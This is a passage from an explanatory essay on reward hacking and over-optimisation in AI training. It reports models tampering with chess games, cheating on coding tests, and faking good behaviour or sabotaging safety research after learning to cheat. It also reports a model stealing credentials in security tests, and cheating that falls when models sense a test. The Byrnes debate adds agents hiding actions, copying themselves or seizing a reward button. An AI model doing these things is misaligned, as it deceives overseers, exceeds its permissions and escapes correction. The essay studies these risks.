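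Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were almost useless. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. Developers often penalise a model for drifting from its starting point, but in these experiments the penalty worked no better than stopping training early.

Random error explains part of the gap between the proxy and gold scores. If a proxy's score is the true score plus random error, and both vary equally, a reply with a proxy score 2 points above average will, on average, have a true score only 1 point above average. But under simple assumptions about the error, it can only slow the improvement in the gold score, not make the score fall, so something else must also be raising the proxy scores of the best-scoring replies. The experiment also compares one network with another, so it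 doesn't show how far reward models can be trusted to match people.

More comparisons help, but slowly. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. When the comparisons are the limit, going from a thousand to a million of them raises the gain by only about 41%. Allowing more drift without more comparisons adds nothing and risks over-optimising. Their formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

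The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, describes an example of over-optimisation in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a nerdy personality, but it also happened to score replies higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. ChatGPT learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained newer models on some of those replies, and several versions mentioned goblins excessively.

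### Cheating in language models

Language models also find ways around automatic checks. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish at chess. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly and tampered with the game in 88% of its runs. The older o1-preview tried to tamper with it in 36%.

Models seem to cheat most when honest work is failing. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models real software problems in an environment sealed so that the answers could not leak. Nearly every model searched for the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to the models' training in environments where such searches were rewarded.

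To test whether its models cheat, Anthropic gives them coding problems that are impossible to solve honestly. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated 37.5% of the time, compared with 45% for Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to cheat, the rates fell to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

Learning to cheat on coding tests can change how a model behaves elsewhere, which is a much more serious problem than the cheating itself. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with exploitable flaws. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, faked good behaviour and reasoned about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The models still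 cheated, but the other misbehaviour did not appear. A likely explanation is that models associate cheating with being bad, and permission breaks the association.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3, on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. The model became more misaligned only in runs where it learned to cheat. Giving it permission to cheat again reduced the misalignment, although another replication found no benefit. Jose and Stastny then used about 56,000 invented documents to try to teach the model in advance that cheating was fine. When asked, the model then agreed that it was, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents.

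Anthropic has since run a larger test, training one of its large models on 80 of its own training environments that it knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the trained model stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key, which the same model never did before this training. It seemed well behaved when there was no sign of a grader. Anthropic tentatively concludes that cheating in training may have contributed to the real incidents of 2026, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Anthropic could not identify a single cause of those incidents, and its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe.

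The effect varies across models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to cheat through reinforcement learning was harder than expected. Cheating on some coding problems spread to others much more readily in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models than in the Qwen 3 family.

Cheating has become rare in some of the newest models. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that the security firm Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios. In one, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time.

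Low cheating rates are harder to trust if a model knows when it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative, but it is a reason to doubt tests of whether training has fixed the problem.

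### Can user feedback correct the reward?

Silver and Sutton think a system is safer if its user's complaints can adjust the reward, as with the fitness assistant. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, a machine maximises paperclips until it has used up the Earth. They reply that signs of human concern could change the reward long before that, much as people revise the goals they set each other when somebody games them. They add that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow AI's self-improvement, but they admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

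Byrnes thinks this leaves the problem unsolved. If the fitness assistant became far more capable than its user, it might get the best heart rate and step count by forcing her to exercise all day under threat. If she could still complain, and the network gave more weight to sleep, the assistant would still force her to exercise, only on a different schedule. Byrnes argues that feedback only selects among rewards built from the available measurements, so careful selection doesn't help if a powerful agent would do something terrible under every one of them.

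Byrnes also doubts that the complaints would get through. Developers already correct rewards by trial and error, as OpenAI did with its Dota rewards. He expects this to work for some time, but to stop working once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. Just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its developers to change its reward might hide what it is doing or copy itself elsewhere.

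Silver and Sutton could answer that their scheme makes the user's satisfaction the top-level goal, so the agent has every reason to listen to the user. But the agent receives that satisfaction as another measurement, which it can also raise by flattering or pressuring the user.

Byrnes thinks that an agent can learn from people without coming to care about them, and that the intuition otherwise comes from ordinary human life. A hunter, for example, can understand exactly what a deer wants without wanting the deer to have it. Language models are a partial exception, because they learn to act by imitating human text and so inherit some human decency. Agents that learn mostly from reward would not, unless the reward supplied it. Byrnes believes that a suitable reward probably exists, since some very capable people are also kind, but says that neither he nor anyone else knows how to write it.

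Neither side has run experiments on the agents they disagree about. Correction has worked on agents too weak to resist it, which is some evidence for Silver and Sutton. But correction depends on developers seeing how an agent really behaves, and the Fable 5.2 result suggests this is already getting harder.

### Would hacking also hold back ability?

A reader who debated this with Byrnes was more hopeful. The reader argued that if agents earn reward for papers that look convincing but are wrong, or for code that passes tests but doesn't work, more training will make them better at faking results but no more capable. Developers who want very capable systems would therefore have to solve reward hacking first, and could then use the same methods to specify good behaviour.

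Byrnes responds by proposing a reward button that people press when they are happy with the result. They learn to wait until they are sure, for example after the code has run for a month or the company has made money. By definition, the agent is then rewarded for what people want, and nobody has to write a formula. The rewards would be rare, but Byrnes expects that any AI capable enough to matter will be able to learn from them. The agent could therefore keep getting more capable, without anyone having solved the underlying problem, until it can take control of the button.

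The reader answered that this puts people back into work that AI was supposed to take over. Waiting for a person to check everything is slow, and the agent could not safely go beyond what an expert can judge. These limits are a serious drawback for something like a research plan, whose benefits may take years to show, but they matter less for a theorem or a product with paying customers. Reward hacking may well slow progress on work that is hard to judge, as the gap between checkable and uncheckable tasks would suggest, but AI's mathematical ability has grown enormously without a general solution to reward hacking.

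### Reward and the agent's own goal

People who expect an agent to take over its reward button assume that it wants the button pressed. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that "reward is not the optimization target". During training, reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the network, strengthening whatever the network was doing when the reward came. Depending on what was strengthened, the agent could end up pursuing reward itself, but it could equally end up pursuing clean floors, or something that merely tended to come just before the reward.

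A person, for example, may know that heroin would feel wonderful and still refuse to try it, because they judge the plan by what they care about now. Byrnes adds that some people with an addiction take a medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward function to fit their values. We admire this in a person, but a designer would be less pleased if an agent protected its current goals from a change in its reward.

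An agent trained on a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In the corridor from the first section, the door was always at the right-hand end, so an agent that had learned "go to the door" and one that had learned "go right" would both get the full return of 7. If the door is moved to the left-hand end, the second agent walks into a wall forever. Lauro Langosco and colleagues saw much the same in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end.

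If training continues, the agent in the corridor will soon learn from its low reward. Byrnes is concerned with mistakes that happen only once because developers can't correct the agent afterward, such as when it edits its reward function or copies itself somewhere they can't reach.

Whether reward becomes the goal of current language models is partly an empirical question. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it works out what its grader will reward and acts on that, and reports that several leading models have reasoned about their graders during training without being prompted to. Anthropic's deliberately corrupted model went further and seemed to pursue a high score on whatever task it was doing. Turner's argument doesn't rule this out, since training can teach an agent to pursue reward. OpenAI's definition covers both a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake and one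 that seeks it to keep some other goal from being trained away. The two would earn the same reward while they were being graded.
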